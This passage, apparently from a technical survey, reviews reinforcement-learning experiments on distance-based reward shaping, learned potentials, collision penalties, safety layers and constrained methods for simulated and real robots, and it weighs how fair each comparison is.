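Distance-to-goal rewards also failed in a task with no walls. The agent moved around a 13 by 13 grid, switching pixels on or off to copy a picture. Distance was the number of wrong pixels. If 20 of the 169 pixels should be on, switching on a random pixel of the blank grid is a mistake 88% of the time. The PPO agents with plain distance rewards learned to avoid switching pixels and never made progress, much like the arm that avoided touching the box. In a similar Minecraft task, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry solved the pixel task and reached a high success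 rate in Minecraft.

These results depend on more than the measure of distance. A DQN agent gradually learned the pixel task from a distance reward, but only when it received the reward at every step instead of once at the end. Sibling Rivalry needed a suitable ε. In the point maze, low values made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while high values left it stuck in the same top corridor. The range of good values shrank in longer U-shaped mazes. Trott and colleagues did not test the shortest path around the walls as a distance measure, which would have removed the trap but requires a map.

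### A ring and a key

Assembly tasks can require similar detours. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to slide a ring to the bottom of a 15 cm peg. They warned that rewarding the arm when the ring is near the bottom of the peg teaches it to put the ring down beside the peg, because it never learns to lift the ring over the top. In another task, the arm had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back.

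The alternative method starts from the solved task. The algorithm makes short random moves away from the goal to find new starting states, and keeps those from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. It then repeats this from the states it kept, so training gradually moves outwards. An agent trained from starting states spread over the whole area reached the goal about 10% of the time in the ring task and 2% in the key task, and only from starts very close to the goal. With the new method, the agent succeeded from many distant starts.

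Florensa and colleagues also added a distance penalty to the success reward. It made little difference on the ring task but considerably worsened performance on the key task. The ring result is milder than their warning suggests, perhaps because training started with the ring already on the peg. They explained that the agent didn't need the penalty when it started near the goal, and that the penalty led it towards a local optimum when it started further away. The penalty was not potential-based, so the test doesn't show whether a potential-based shaping term would have had the same effect.

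### Where distance rewards helped

Distance rewards did better in other robot experiments. In *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019) trained a simulated industrial arm to move its hand to a target, using DDPG with hindsight replay. They reported that dense rewards worked better than sparse ones, the opposite of what Andrychowicz and colleagues found, but they mentioned this only in passing and gave no figures. Their reward penalised distance and large joint angles, but it also included a bonus of 100 for reaching the target, which the earlier distance formulas lacked.

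The main result is that the location of the targets alone could make the same reward look poor or excellent, which makes it difficult to compare rewards across papers. With the reward, algorithm and settings fixed, the success rate was about 40% when targets could be anywhere within the arm's reach, about 20% when they were in a box around the robot's base, and nearly 100% when they were in a box half a metre away.

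Other studies do give figures for reaching tasks. In *Curious Meta-Controller* (2019), a three-jointed arm learned from camera images. The algorithms DDPG and CACLA both converged when the reward used the distance between hand and target. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, DDPG didn't improve and CACLA averaged below 0.5. *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives* (2022) used a five-jointed arm. PPO did well when it received the distance reward at every step, but didn't reliably reach the goal when distance counted only at the last step. This delay may also have contributed to the failures of the plain distance reward in Trott and colleagues' tests.

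Faster learning does not always lead to a better final policy. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a distance reward with a constant reward of −1 per step on a two-jointed reaching arm, using soft actor-critic (SAC) with the same settings and 30 runs for each reward. Learning was faster with the distance reward, but the final policies trained with the constant penalty reached large targets about three times as fast, and small targets about twice as fast, as those trained with the distance reward. With small targets, they also scored higher on the distance reward than the policies trained on it.

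These two versions also differed in when training episodes ended. Episodes with the distance reward always lasted 1,000 steps, while those with the constant penalty ended once the arm's tip was in the target and almost still. This requirement to stop may partly explain why the constant-penalty policies also stayed in the target longer.

The constant penalty also worked only when an untrained agent reached the goal often enough by chance. Vasan and colleagues recommended at least 10 successes in the first 20,000 steps. After adjusting the time limit to meet this threshold, they trained four real robots from camera images, each within two to three hours. The constant penalty is one of the simple fixes that Koenig and Simmons analysed.

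*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Over five runs, an agent rewarded for the direction and size of each turn learned faster than one given a constant −1 per step, but both reached the same final performance.

The tasks differ in ways that could explain much of this disagreement.

| Task | Likely problem for a distance reward | Result |
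|---|---|---|
| Moving a hand to a target | None if the way is clear | Fast learning |
| Pushing, sliding or lifting an object | Clumsy contact often moves the object further away | No task solved |
| Copying a picture | Most early changes are mistakes | PPO failed, DQN learned slowly |
| Walking around a wall | The route first leads away from the goal | Goal never reached |
| Inserting and turning a key | The right sequence of moves doesn't steadily reduce distance | Worse than without the distance penalty |

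The results suggest that a distance reward is most useful when the agent can approach the goal directly and early mistakes are easy to reverse. However, none of these experiments varied either feature alone across a range of tasks. The choice of algorithm, the timing of the reward and the use of a success bonus may also have affected the results.

### Learning from earlier mazes

If the designer doesn't know which distance matters, an agent can try to learn it from easier versions of the task. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, tested this with a rod that had to move and turn through a maze until its tip touched a target. Each maze had five beacons whose signals weakened with distance, and the rod's tip could sense all five.

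The agent first learned to solve a small maze, 10 by 10 or 15 by 15. It then fitted a simple formula that predicted the value of each position it had visited from the five signals there. In a new maze, the agent used this formula to set a starting value for each position and discarded its old table of values, because the old positions did not correspond to the new ones. Wiewiora proved that this is equivalent to using the formula as a fixed potential.

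Konidaris and Barto tested the agents in a 40 by 40 maze against a baseline agent that started with the same value everywhere. Agents with the learned formula needed significantly fewer steps to reach the target for the first time, even after training on just one small maze. Over repeated attempts, they took slightly longer to converge than an agent with low uniform starting values, apparently because they had to unlearn estimates that were too optimistic.

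In one experiment, every maze had a beacon on the target, so that beacon's signal indicated how close the agent was to the target. The learned formula could succeed by using only that signal, which amounts to a distance rule. In another experiment, three beacons stood to the left of the target, above it and to its right. The agent then had to combine several signals, and it found the target even faster.

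The experiment did not include a hand-written distance reward for comparison, although the beacon on the target would have made one easy to write. It shows that experience from small mazes can help in a larger one, but not that learning the rule is better than being given it. Konidaris and Barto also warned that an unlucky set of training mazes could make an agent perform worse than one with no training.

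### Learning how many actions remain

In a maze, the number of actions needed to reach the goal is a better guide than straight-line distance. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate this number from recorded behaviour. The network maps each state to a point in an abstract space, where the distance between two points approximates the minimum number of actions needed to get from one state to the other.

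The training data doesn't include the true minimum, but every recording gives an upper limit. If one recording takes 12 actions to get from state A to state B and another takes 7, the minimum is at most 7. The training method pulls each estimate towards the recorded counts and adds a penalty when the estimate exceeds one of them. Pairs of states that are close together in a recording get more weight, because a long recorded route is more likely to include detours.

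Steccanella and Jonsson used minus the estimated number of actions to the goal as a potential for reward shaping. They tested it on four standard control tasks, with 10 runs each, and compared it with the same algorithms without shaping. In Mountain Car, shaping led to faster learning and a higher total reward, but it made little difference in the other three tasks.

They attributed this to a mismatch between the chosen goal and the task reward. In Cart Pole, for instance, they chose a single goal state, with the cart at the centre and the pole upright and still, but the task rewards keeping the pole balanced wherever the cart is. Even an accurate estimate of the distance to that state would be a poor guide to the task reward.

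The comparison gave the shaped agent an advantage, because the recordings came from agents that were learning the same tasks. In Mountain Car, the network learned from 100 recorded episodes, the best of which scored −112. Since the reward was −1 per step, the car must have reached the top in at least one of them. The unshaped agent started without any of this data. A fairer baseline would have received the same recordings or an equal amount of extra practice.

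The comparisons did not include a hand-written distance either. Mountain Car would have been a useful test of one, since the car must first move away from the goal to build up speed. The learned distance has a weakness there too, because it is the same in both directions. The car needs fewer actions to roll down a hill than to climb it, so the estimate can be too low for the climb.

### The agent's own values as a potential

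A potential based on the agent's own estimates needs no recordings or earlier tasks. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set it to a multiple of the highest current Q-value in each state:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s,a)

For each stored move, the algorithm calculates this potential for the states before and after the move, adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, and then makes the usual Q-learning update. For example, if the highest Q-values are 2 before the move and 3 after it, with η = 2 and γ = 0.99, the shaping term is 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94. If learning converges, the potential settles at η/(1 + η) times the true optimal value, which is two-thirds of that value when η = 2.

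Adamczyk and colleagues compared the method with DQN without shaping on 40 Atari games, using five runs of 10 million steps per setting. The median score across the games rose from 45% to 60% of a human player's. They tried six positive values of η from 0.5 to 10, and values near 2 gave the best results overall. With the best of the six chosen for each game, there were gains over the baseline of more than 10% in 21 games and losses in six.

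These game-by-game results probably overstate the benefit. In each game, the baseline was compared with the highest of the shaped agent's six noisy averages, which favours settings that were lucky. Separate runs with the chosen value of η would have removed this bias.

The proof of convergence does not cover the Atari settings. It requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and the smallest positive η in the Atari tests was about 100 times this limit. The method can evidently work outside the proven range, though the theory does not explain why. In a small grid with γ = 0.8, where the limit is 0.11, performance was best at about three times the limit, and convergence took roughly 20% fewer steps.

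Another result in the same paper suggests a different possible reason for the gains. In a simple form of value learning, using this potential is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same number. At η = 2, the learning rate triples and the reward falls to a third. The equivalence isn't exact for the DQN agents, but part of their improvement could have come from a similar change in update size. Testing this would require training an agent without shaping and with a retuned learning rate.

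Adamczyk and colleagues did not compare the method with a distance reward. Many Atari games have no single goal to measure distance from, and one attraction of the method is that it doesn't need one. But the method can't supply information that the agent lacks. Until the agent finds some reward, its Q-values mainly reflect its network's initial weights.

### Preferences from a vision-language model

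*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, from June 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison because it tests hand-written and learned rewards on the same tasks. The learned potential comes from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The process works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the algorithm saves camera images of what happens.
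2. Every 4,000 steps, the algorithm picks 20 pairs of images and asks the vision-language model which image in each pair is closer to a goal described in words, such as "Open a drawer."
3. A smaller network learns to score single images so that the preferred ones tend to get higher scores.
4. The algorithm converts each score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and sets it to zero at the end of an episode.
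5. It recalculates the stored rewards with the new potential, and the agent continues learning.

The tests used seven simulated robot tasks, four on a table and three in a kitchen. All agents used SAC, with five runs of a million steps for each method. The comparisons included the sparse task reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, and an earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the sparse reward instead of using it as a potential. In the kitchen, the hand-written reward penalised only the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target position.

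The learned potential beat the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two of them. Without guidance, many runs never reached the goal. In the window and microwave opening tasks, adding the score directly to the reward worked about as well as the potential, but in three other tasks it stopped the agent from learning a good policy. Both methods used the same kind of preferences, so the potential form seems to have offered some protection from errors in those preferences. The theoretical guarantee is less certain because of how the method updates stored rewards.

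The learned potential clearly outperformed the hand-written reward only at pressing a button. It did much worse than that reward at opening a drawer and opening a door. The paper concludes that a learned potential will generally be slower than a good hand-written reward, because the potential has to be learned during training.

The model's preferences were often wrong. Across the seven tasks, 48% to 75% were correct, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. In the table tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Accuracy didn't fully predict success. The agent quickly learned to open the window, where only 55% of the preferences were correct, but learned more slowly in the kitchen, where 60% to 75% were correct. The kitchen tasks were harder to explore, which may explain the difference.

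A further test on the door replaced the vision-language model with a distance rule. The rule selected the image in which the door was closer to its target position or, if there was no difference, the one in which the gripper was closer to the handle. The algorithm then flipped a fixed share of these preferences. Over 20 runs per setting, more accurate preferences generally led to faster learning, and gains appeared from 60% accuracy upwards. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a fair comparison of the two sources, because the distance rule and the vision-language model supplied preferences to the same learning method.

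However, the test defines accuracy as agreement with the distance rule. If the vision-language model chose an image because the gripper had a better hold on the handle, that choice could count as an error even if it was more useful. The test therefore shows that distance works well for a door with nothing in the way, but not which source would do better if the robot had to take a detour.

Even agents that received only wrong answers eventually did better than the sparse-reward agent, after a slower start. The paper suggests that wrong guidance may still have encouraged exploration. The amount of stored experience could also have contributed, because agents with learned guidance trained on their latest 200,000 moves, while those with sparse or hand-written rewards kept up to a million. Testing a sparse-reward agent with the smaller store would have shown how much of the gain came from guidance.

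### What the comparisons leave open

Most of these experiments cannot separate the effect of a reward's source from the effect of how it is used. The kitchen tasks used distance as a plain reward and the learned score as either a plain addition or a potential. They did not test distance as a potential, so an advantage for the learned potential could come from better information or from the safer form.

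Tuning effort was also unequal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several distance formulas and concluded that none worked, while Trott and colleagues chose a different ε for each type of task. In the kitchen tasks, the learning rate for all methods was chosen using the distance reward, which probably favoured that reward. Müller and Kudenko's results with offsets show how much such choices can matter.

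Learned guidance also requires prior training or extra computation that a count of training steps leaves out. Konidaris and Barto's agents had already practised in other mazes, and Steccanella and Jonsson's network relied on recordings from agents trained on the same tasks. Over a million steps, the vision-language method queries a model with billions of parameters about 5,000 times. A distance rule needs none of this, but someone has to choose a suitable distance measure, and the agent must have access to the positions used to calculate it.

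The choice of tasks limits the conclusions too. Trott and colleagues chose tasks in which distance creates local optima, so their results show that plain distance rewards can fail badly, but not how often they do. Reaching tasks favor distance rewards, because a hand in open space can usually move straight to its target. To find out when learning a potential is worth the effort, an experiment would have to compare a distance potential with a learned one on both kinds of task, using the same algorithm and number of tuning attempts for each and counting all earlier experience.

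Even that experiment would also have to count violations to measure safety. In Konidaris and Barto's mazes, hitting an obstacle left the rod where it was and carried no larger penalty than any other step. A potential that led the rod to the target sooner but caused more collisions would have counted as an improvement.

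## Safety experiments with hand-set penalties and distances

A designer can add hand-set penalties to the reward, either for each safety violation or for coming close to a hazard. Both kinds of penalty need information that distance to the goal does not provide. Several experiments have tested such rewards by counting collisions and other violations.

### Progress as reward, hazards as cost

Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, treats the two kinds of distance separately. OpenAI released the original version, Safety Gym, in 2019. In its PointGoal task, a robot drives across a plane to a goal, which moves each time the robot reaches it. The robot earns reward for reaching the goal and for moving towards it (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2023, *ROSARL*). Entering a hazard adds to a separate constraint cost and leaves the reward unchanged. Other tasks reward forward movement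 and count excessive speed as a cost.

An agent trained on reward alone therefore has no incentive to avoid hazards. If a hazard lies between the robot and the goal, going straight through it earns the same reward sooner than going around it. In OpenAI's original tests, the standard algorithm TRPO, which ignored costs, accumulated far more cost than TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which took costs into account. TRPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. CPO tries to keep every policy update within the cost limit.

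This result shows that progress towards a goal is a poor guide to safety, but it does not show that rewarding progress makes an agent more dangerous. An agent rewarded only on arrival would also prefer the straight line, since discounting favours the quicker route. It might enter more hazards during training, because it would wander for longer.

### Penalty margins and corrected actions

A natural remedy is to penalise the agent for coming near a boundary, so that it turns back before crossing it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) compares this with a method that corrects the agent's actions and leaves the reward unchanged.

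The experiments used four tasks. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball to follow a target, in one or three dimensions, and its reward rose as the ball got closer to the target. In the other two, the agent used a spaceship's engines to steer it through a corridor or around a diamond-shaped arena, and received a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise. Crossing a boundary ended the episode and counted as a violation.

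Dalal and colleagues used the DDPG learning algorithm and applied a penalty whenever the object was within a set margin of a boundary. The penalty was −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship. They tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten runs for each. The space was 1 unit wide for the ball and the corridor.

The alternative, called a safety layer, checks each action before the agent takes it. A small neural network estimates how strongly the action will affect a safety signal, such as the ball's position. If c is the current signal, a the proposed action and g the network's estimate of the effect per unit of action, the predicted next signal is c + g·a. When this exceeds the limit C, the layer makes the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit:

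corrected action = a − λg, where λ = (c + g·a − C)/(g·g).

Suppose the ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 before the next decision. If the agent proposes a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.95. Then λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the corrected velocity is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball to the limit.

With the safety layer, the agents committed no violations in any of the ten runs on any task. With penalties, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every margin. The best margin differed from task to task, and violations did not consistently rise or fall as the margin grew.

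In the ball tasks, agents trained with the penalties earned more than plain DDPG agents but less than agents with the safety layer. In the spaceship tasks, plain DDPG never learned a reasonable policy, and adding the penalty made the results worse, with large negative returns. The penalty's size may explain this, since a single penalty cancelled the whole reward for reaching the target. Only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

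The comparison favoured the safety layer in some respects. Dalal and colleagues trained the layer's network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes could end at a boundary, but the count of zero leaves them out. They also tried only one penalty size for each type of task. The layer needs a signal that responds almost at once to the agent's actions, and its formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. It started correcting the ball 0.1 before the real boundary to leave room for error. It looks only one step ahead, which would not be enough for a car that brakes slowly.

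The network's average error was also a poor guide to safety. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted that data more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well. The data was less varied, so a low error was weaker evidence of safety.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

If a penalty is too small, the best policy may still accept some violations, as it does on the six-cell grid when the pit costs less than 0.171. If it is too large, learning slows down. Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for the smallest penalty that makes safe behaviour optimal without knowing the task's exact rewards. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the chance of ending in an unsafe state. Their formula for the reward on entering such a state is

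the lower of R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D/C,

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards the environment can give. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. It is meant to be 1 when actions have predictable effects, and to approach 0 as chance takes over.

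For example, if rewards range from −0.1 to 1, the longest expected episode is 20 steps and C = 1, the formula gives a penalty of −1.1 × 20 = −22. If random slips reduce C to 0.5, the penalty becomes −44. It has to be larger because the agent must accept longer detours for smaller gains in safety.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any reward below the formula's value guarantees a safe optimal policy, and that any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe. The second claim is too strong. Suppose an agent has one choice, between a goal worth 1 and an unsafe state, and rewards range from −1 to 1. D and C are both 1, so the formula gives −2, but a reward of −1 at the unsafe state is enough to make the goal the better choice. The formula is therefore better read as giving a penalty large enough for any rewards in the range, which can be much larger than a particular task requires.

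The formula also gives no finite penalty when C is zero. C is based on the largest difference, from any state, between two policies' chances of ending safely. It is the smallest such value over all pairs of different policies. If a robot can pass a rock safely on either side, two different policies are equally safe from every state, so C is zero. Leaving out equally safe pairs would seem to fix this.

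The theorem also assumes no discounting and covers only unsafe states that end the episode. It treats all these states as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a child.

In practice, the agent can't calculate D or C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the formula with an estimate based on the agent's learned values. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far, and uses the lowest minus the highest as the reward for entering an unsafe state. This estimate starts at zero and can only become more severe. The first violations therefore receive small penalties, and an overestimated value makes the penalty permanently too large.

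On a small grid with lava, fixed penalties traded safety against learning speed, as expected, and the estimated penalty balanced the two well. A harder test used a version of PointGoal in which any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO all earned high returns but collided often, even though the constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. TRPO with the estimated penalty collided far less often. Its returns were lower, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute to the reward for moving towards the goal. A robot that takes a wide path around hazards collects that reward more slowly.

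### When collision penalties are too high

A large penalty can also stop an agent from doing its task, especially when the task involves touching things. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to press a button. They sharply increased the collision penalty and trained the robot with Domino, a method that simultaneously learns several ways to do a task. The resulting policies avoided the button entirely, and their returns fell to nearly zero.

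Braun and colleagues used a second method, which searches over whole movements before it trains the policies, to show that pressing the button was still worthwhile under the higher penalty. Its returns fell too, but they stayed much higher than Domino's, and all of its policies pressed the button. Avoiding contact was therefore a local optimum. An unskilled robot's early attempts mostly end in collisions, so it learns to keep away before it learns to press the button properly. Andrychowicz and colleagues' arm stopped touching the box for much the same reason, although its reward penalised distance to the goal rather than collisions. Domino's search for variety may also have led its policies to avoid contact, and a test with an ordinary algorithm would help to settle this.

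A low collision count can hide the same failure. In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms to push a moving cube and to lift a bar off a conveyor belt. One baseline had the lowest collision rate in the cube trials, 3%, but succeeded in only 5% of them. On a real robot, the same baseline failed all ten attempts to remove the bar because it hardly touched it.

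Their own method did better by penalizing the arm for being close to obstacles. The penalty applies only within a set safety distance and is roughly inversely proportional to the remaining gap. A second term rewards movements away from the nearest obstacle. The table compares the full method with a version that lacks both terms, across 100 simulated trials per task and ten real ones.

| Task | Success without / with | Collisions without / with |
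|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube, simulated | 79% / 89% | 12% / 5% |
| Lifting a bar, simulated | 90% / 98% | 7% / 1% |
| Lifting a bar, real robot | 60% / 90% | 30% / 10% |

Success rose and collisions fell in every case, though the differences in collisions amount to only a few trials. Both versions started from a demonstrated movement and were guided towards safe positions, which probably made it easier to add a penalty without discouraging contact.

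### A repulsive field around obstacles

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a hand-written hazard distance. A simulated arm had to move its hand past two pillars to a goal, and the straight line to every goal ran through at least one pillar. The policy received the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but no information about the pillars. Each pillar drifted by up to 15 mm, but its usual position was the same in every episode, so the agent could learn it from experience.

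The reward combined distance to the goal with distance to the pillars.

| Term | Contribution at each step |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | minus the distance in metres |
| Arrival at the goal | 5, once |
| Progress | the reduction in distance to the goal, if any |
| Uneven movement | −0.03 × squared change in the size of the action |
| Repulsive field | −1.5 × field strength |
| Height | a penalty for rising above the pillars |
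| Collision | −0.2 for each step inside a pillar |
| Time | −0.05 |

The progress term rewards approach without penalising retreat, the same flaw that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to ride in circles. The flaw does no harm here because moving back and forth earns at most about 0.04 per step, less than the time penalty.

The field starts 8 cm from a pillar's surface. For a gap of x cm, its strength is

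((8 − x)/8)²,

which rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at the surface and stays at 1 inside. At 4 cm the agent loses 0.375 per step, and at the surface it loses 1.5. Roboticists call this an artificial potential field, but it is not a potential in the sense of the 1999 theorem. Hao subtracts the field itself and not the change in it, so that the best path moves away from the pillars.

All the agents trained with pillars 30 mm in radius. Hao then tested them with pillars up to 55 mm in radius, using PPO with 30 runs per reward and 50 goals per run. Safe success means reaching the goal without a collision.

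| Pillar radius | Safe success, no field | Safe success, field | Collisions, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 92.5% | 94.3% | 0% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% | 0% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% | 0% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% | 0% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% | 0.9% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% | 5.3% |

Without the field, the collision rate rose from 6.5% at the training size to 30.1% at 35 mm, 66.7% at 40 mm and 90.4% at 55 mm. These agents also lacked the height penalty, but agents that lacked only the field did no better.

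The difference comes from how closely the agents passed the pillars during training. A reward that penalises only contact is the same at 1 mm from the surface as at 5 cm, and the shortest path passes close to the pillars. Agents trained without the field came within 9.6 mm of the surface on average, compared with 47.9 mm for agents trained with it. Neither group could sense the pillars, so both kept to the paths they had learned when the pillars were enlarged. Adding 25 mm to the radius closed the 9.6 mm gap and reduced the 47.9 mm gap to 22.9 mm.

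A larger collision penalty did not have this effect. Hao raised it from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten runs each. The average gap was 9.9 mm with a penalty of 5 and 17.3 mm with a penalty of 10, and safe success at 55 mm was 8.8% and 18.0%. Showing the agents the pillars' positions and sizes didn't help much either. Without the field, they still collided in 83.1% of episodes at 55 mm, compared with at most 1.2% with it. They had trained with only one pillar size, so they had little reason to learn to use that information.

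The field also reduced collisions during training. Half of the runs with it had stopped colliding by the first check, after 15,000 steps. Without it, the median time to stop colliding was 127,500 steps, counting nine runs that were still colliding when training ended at 150,000.

Agents with the field were safer, but their average path was about 19% longer, at 0.57 m instead of 0.48 m. At the training size, they failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of episodes. Most of these failures involved the goals furthest from the pillars, and Hao did not establish why. Results were less reliable with two other algorithms, SAC and TD3. At the training size, agents with the field had safe success rates of 85.5% and 88.7%, compared with 99.2% and 100% without it, because two of the 20 runs for each algorithm mostly failed to reach the goal.

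Halving the field's weight reduced the average gap to 25 mm and raised collisions at 55 mm to 42.8%. Doubling the weight cut collisions to 1.4%, but the path grew to 0.76 m, and in three of ten runs the agent never learned to reach the goal.

The simulated hand could pass through a pillar, and the collision check ignored the rest of the arm, so these rates are weak evidence of how a real robot would perform. Hao also did not vary the pillar size during training. Varying it might have taught agents to stay away from the pillar without a field.

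### A goal close to an obstacle

In Hao's experiment, even the nearest goals lay just outside the field when the pillars were in their usual positions. A goal inside the field creates a conflict, because the agent is rewarded for approaching the goal but penalized for approaching the hazard.

Suppose the goal is 1 cm from a pillar's surface, the agent approaches it head-on, and the reward includes only two of Hao's terms, the distance to the goal and the field. At the goal, the distance penalty is zero, but the field penalty is about 1.15 per step. At 7.8 cm from the surface, the distance penalty is 0.068 and the field penalty is almost zero. The total penalty is lowest there, so the agent stays 6.8 cm short of its goal. For the total to be lowest at the goal, the field's weight would have to fall from 1.5 to about 0.046, which would leave very little protection elsewhere.

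An arrival reward can make it optimal to enter the field. Hao's bonus of 5 easily outweighs the reward lost during a step or two there. But an agent that has never reached the goal has not experienced the bonus, only a reward that falls as it gets closer. It can therefore settle outside the field, much as the robot with the high collision penalty learned to avoid the button.

The designer could make the field narrower than the gap around the goal, but this reduces protection everywhere. When Hao halved the field's width to 4 cm, collisions with the largest pillars rose to 42.2%. Using the field as a true potential would leave the goal optimal, but the best path would again run close to the pillars.

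### Weighted sums and constraints

All these rewards are weighted sums, so enough progress can compensate for some danger, whereas a separate constraint sets a cost limit that progress cannot offset. In the example above, a limit of zero collisions would allow the agent to reach a goal 1 cm from the pillar, as long as it did not touch the pillar.

A constraint is easier to specify than a penalty when the designer knows how much unsafe behavior is acceptable but not how much reward to give up to avoid it. If the rewards double, a penalty must double to have the same effect, while a constraint's limit stays the same. A constraint can also express compromises that a fixed penalty can't. On the six-cell grid, a penalty on either side of the 0.171 threshold makes a single route best in every episode. If the designer will accept one fall in every two episodes, the best policy picks between the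 routes at random and earns about 0.81 on average, not counting falls. No penalty singles out that policy, because even at exactly 0.171 every mixture of the two routes is equally good.

When the limit is zero, this advantage disappears in theory, since a large enough penalty also makes the safe route best. What matters then is how well each method learns. Lagrangian methods use a weighted sum too, but they update the weight after each batch of episodes:

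new weight = old weight + step size × (measured cost − limit).

The weight can't fall below zero. If the limit is positive, the weight drops again once the agent becomes safe enough, but if the limit is zero, it can never drop, because the cost is never negative. *SB-TRPO* argues that results then depend heavily on the starting weight, with a low one allowing unsafe behaviour and a high one making the agent too cautious. Its method requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. The table gives results at a limit of zero on a hard version of PointGoal, averaged over five runs.

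| Method | Reward | Cost | Episodes without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| *SB-TRPO* | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

CPO was the safest of the four methods, but its negative reward suggests that the robot tended to move away from its goals. None of the methods came close to eliminating violations, even though the limit was zero. When the limit was loosened to 15, the existing methods became less safe on easier tasks without earning much more reward, and on harder tasks they gained only a modest amount. The limit therefore has to be chosen as carefully as a penalty.

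*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared constrained and penalty-based methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks at the usual limit of 25, with five runs each. The penalty method IPO, whose penalty rises steeply near the limit, exceeded the limit on eight tasks, often slightly. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. EPO, which adjusts its penalty with a neural network, exceeded it on only one but earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on seven.

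Belouadah and colleagues attribute part of the trouble with Lagrangian methods to delay, because the penalty weight keeps rising until the agent is safe and may be too high by then. Their method adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is over the limit, and it stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. They used one correction strength for locomotion and another for navigation, so some tuning remained. IPO and EPO are more elaborate than a fixed penalty, so the results don't show how well a carefully chosen fixed penalty would do.

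Like a collision penalty, a constraint on collisions does not distinguish between a hand 1 mm from an obstacle and one 5 cm away, so it offers no protection if the obstacle turns out to be larger than expected. To get a margin, the designer would have to constrain closeness itself, for instance by limiting the time the hand spends within 5 cm of a pillar. Unlike a ban on coming that close, this limit could leave enough time to reach a goal near the surface. Hao tested no constrained methods and suggests this approach for future work.

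## Safety experiments with learned estimates of danger

Hao's repulsive field worked because the designer knew how to measure the distance to each pillar and chose a suitable margin. A safety critic learns from experience which situations are dangerous. It can also learn things that distance doesn't measure, such as whether a fast car still has room to stop.

### Two update rules

The most common safety critic, a Q-value with costs in place of rewards, updates its estimate after each move from s to s' with constraint cost c:

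Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + η [ c + γQ_c(s',a') − Q_c(s,a) ]

Here a' is the action that the current policy takes in s'. The result is the discounted sum of the costs still to come.

The other form, known as reachability, predicts the worst violation still to come. It needs a safety measure h(s) that is negative in safe states and positive in violations, such as minus the gap to the nearest obstacle. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, move their estimate R(s,a) towards

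(1 − γ)h(s') + γ max[ h(s'), R(s',a') ].

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot's next move leaves it 0.5 m from a pillar. If the critic predicts that the robot will later pass within 0.1 m of the pillar, the new target is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.14. If it predicts that the gap will grow, the target is −0.5. A critic that sums collision costs gives 0 in both cases, because neither path includes a collision.

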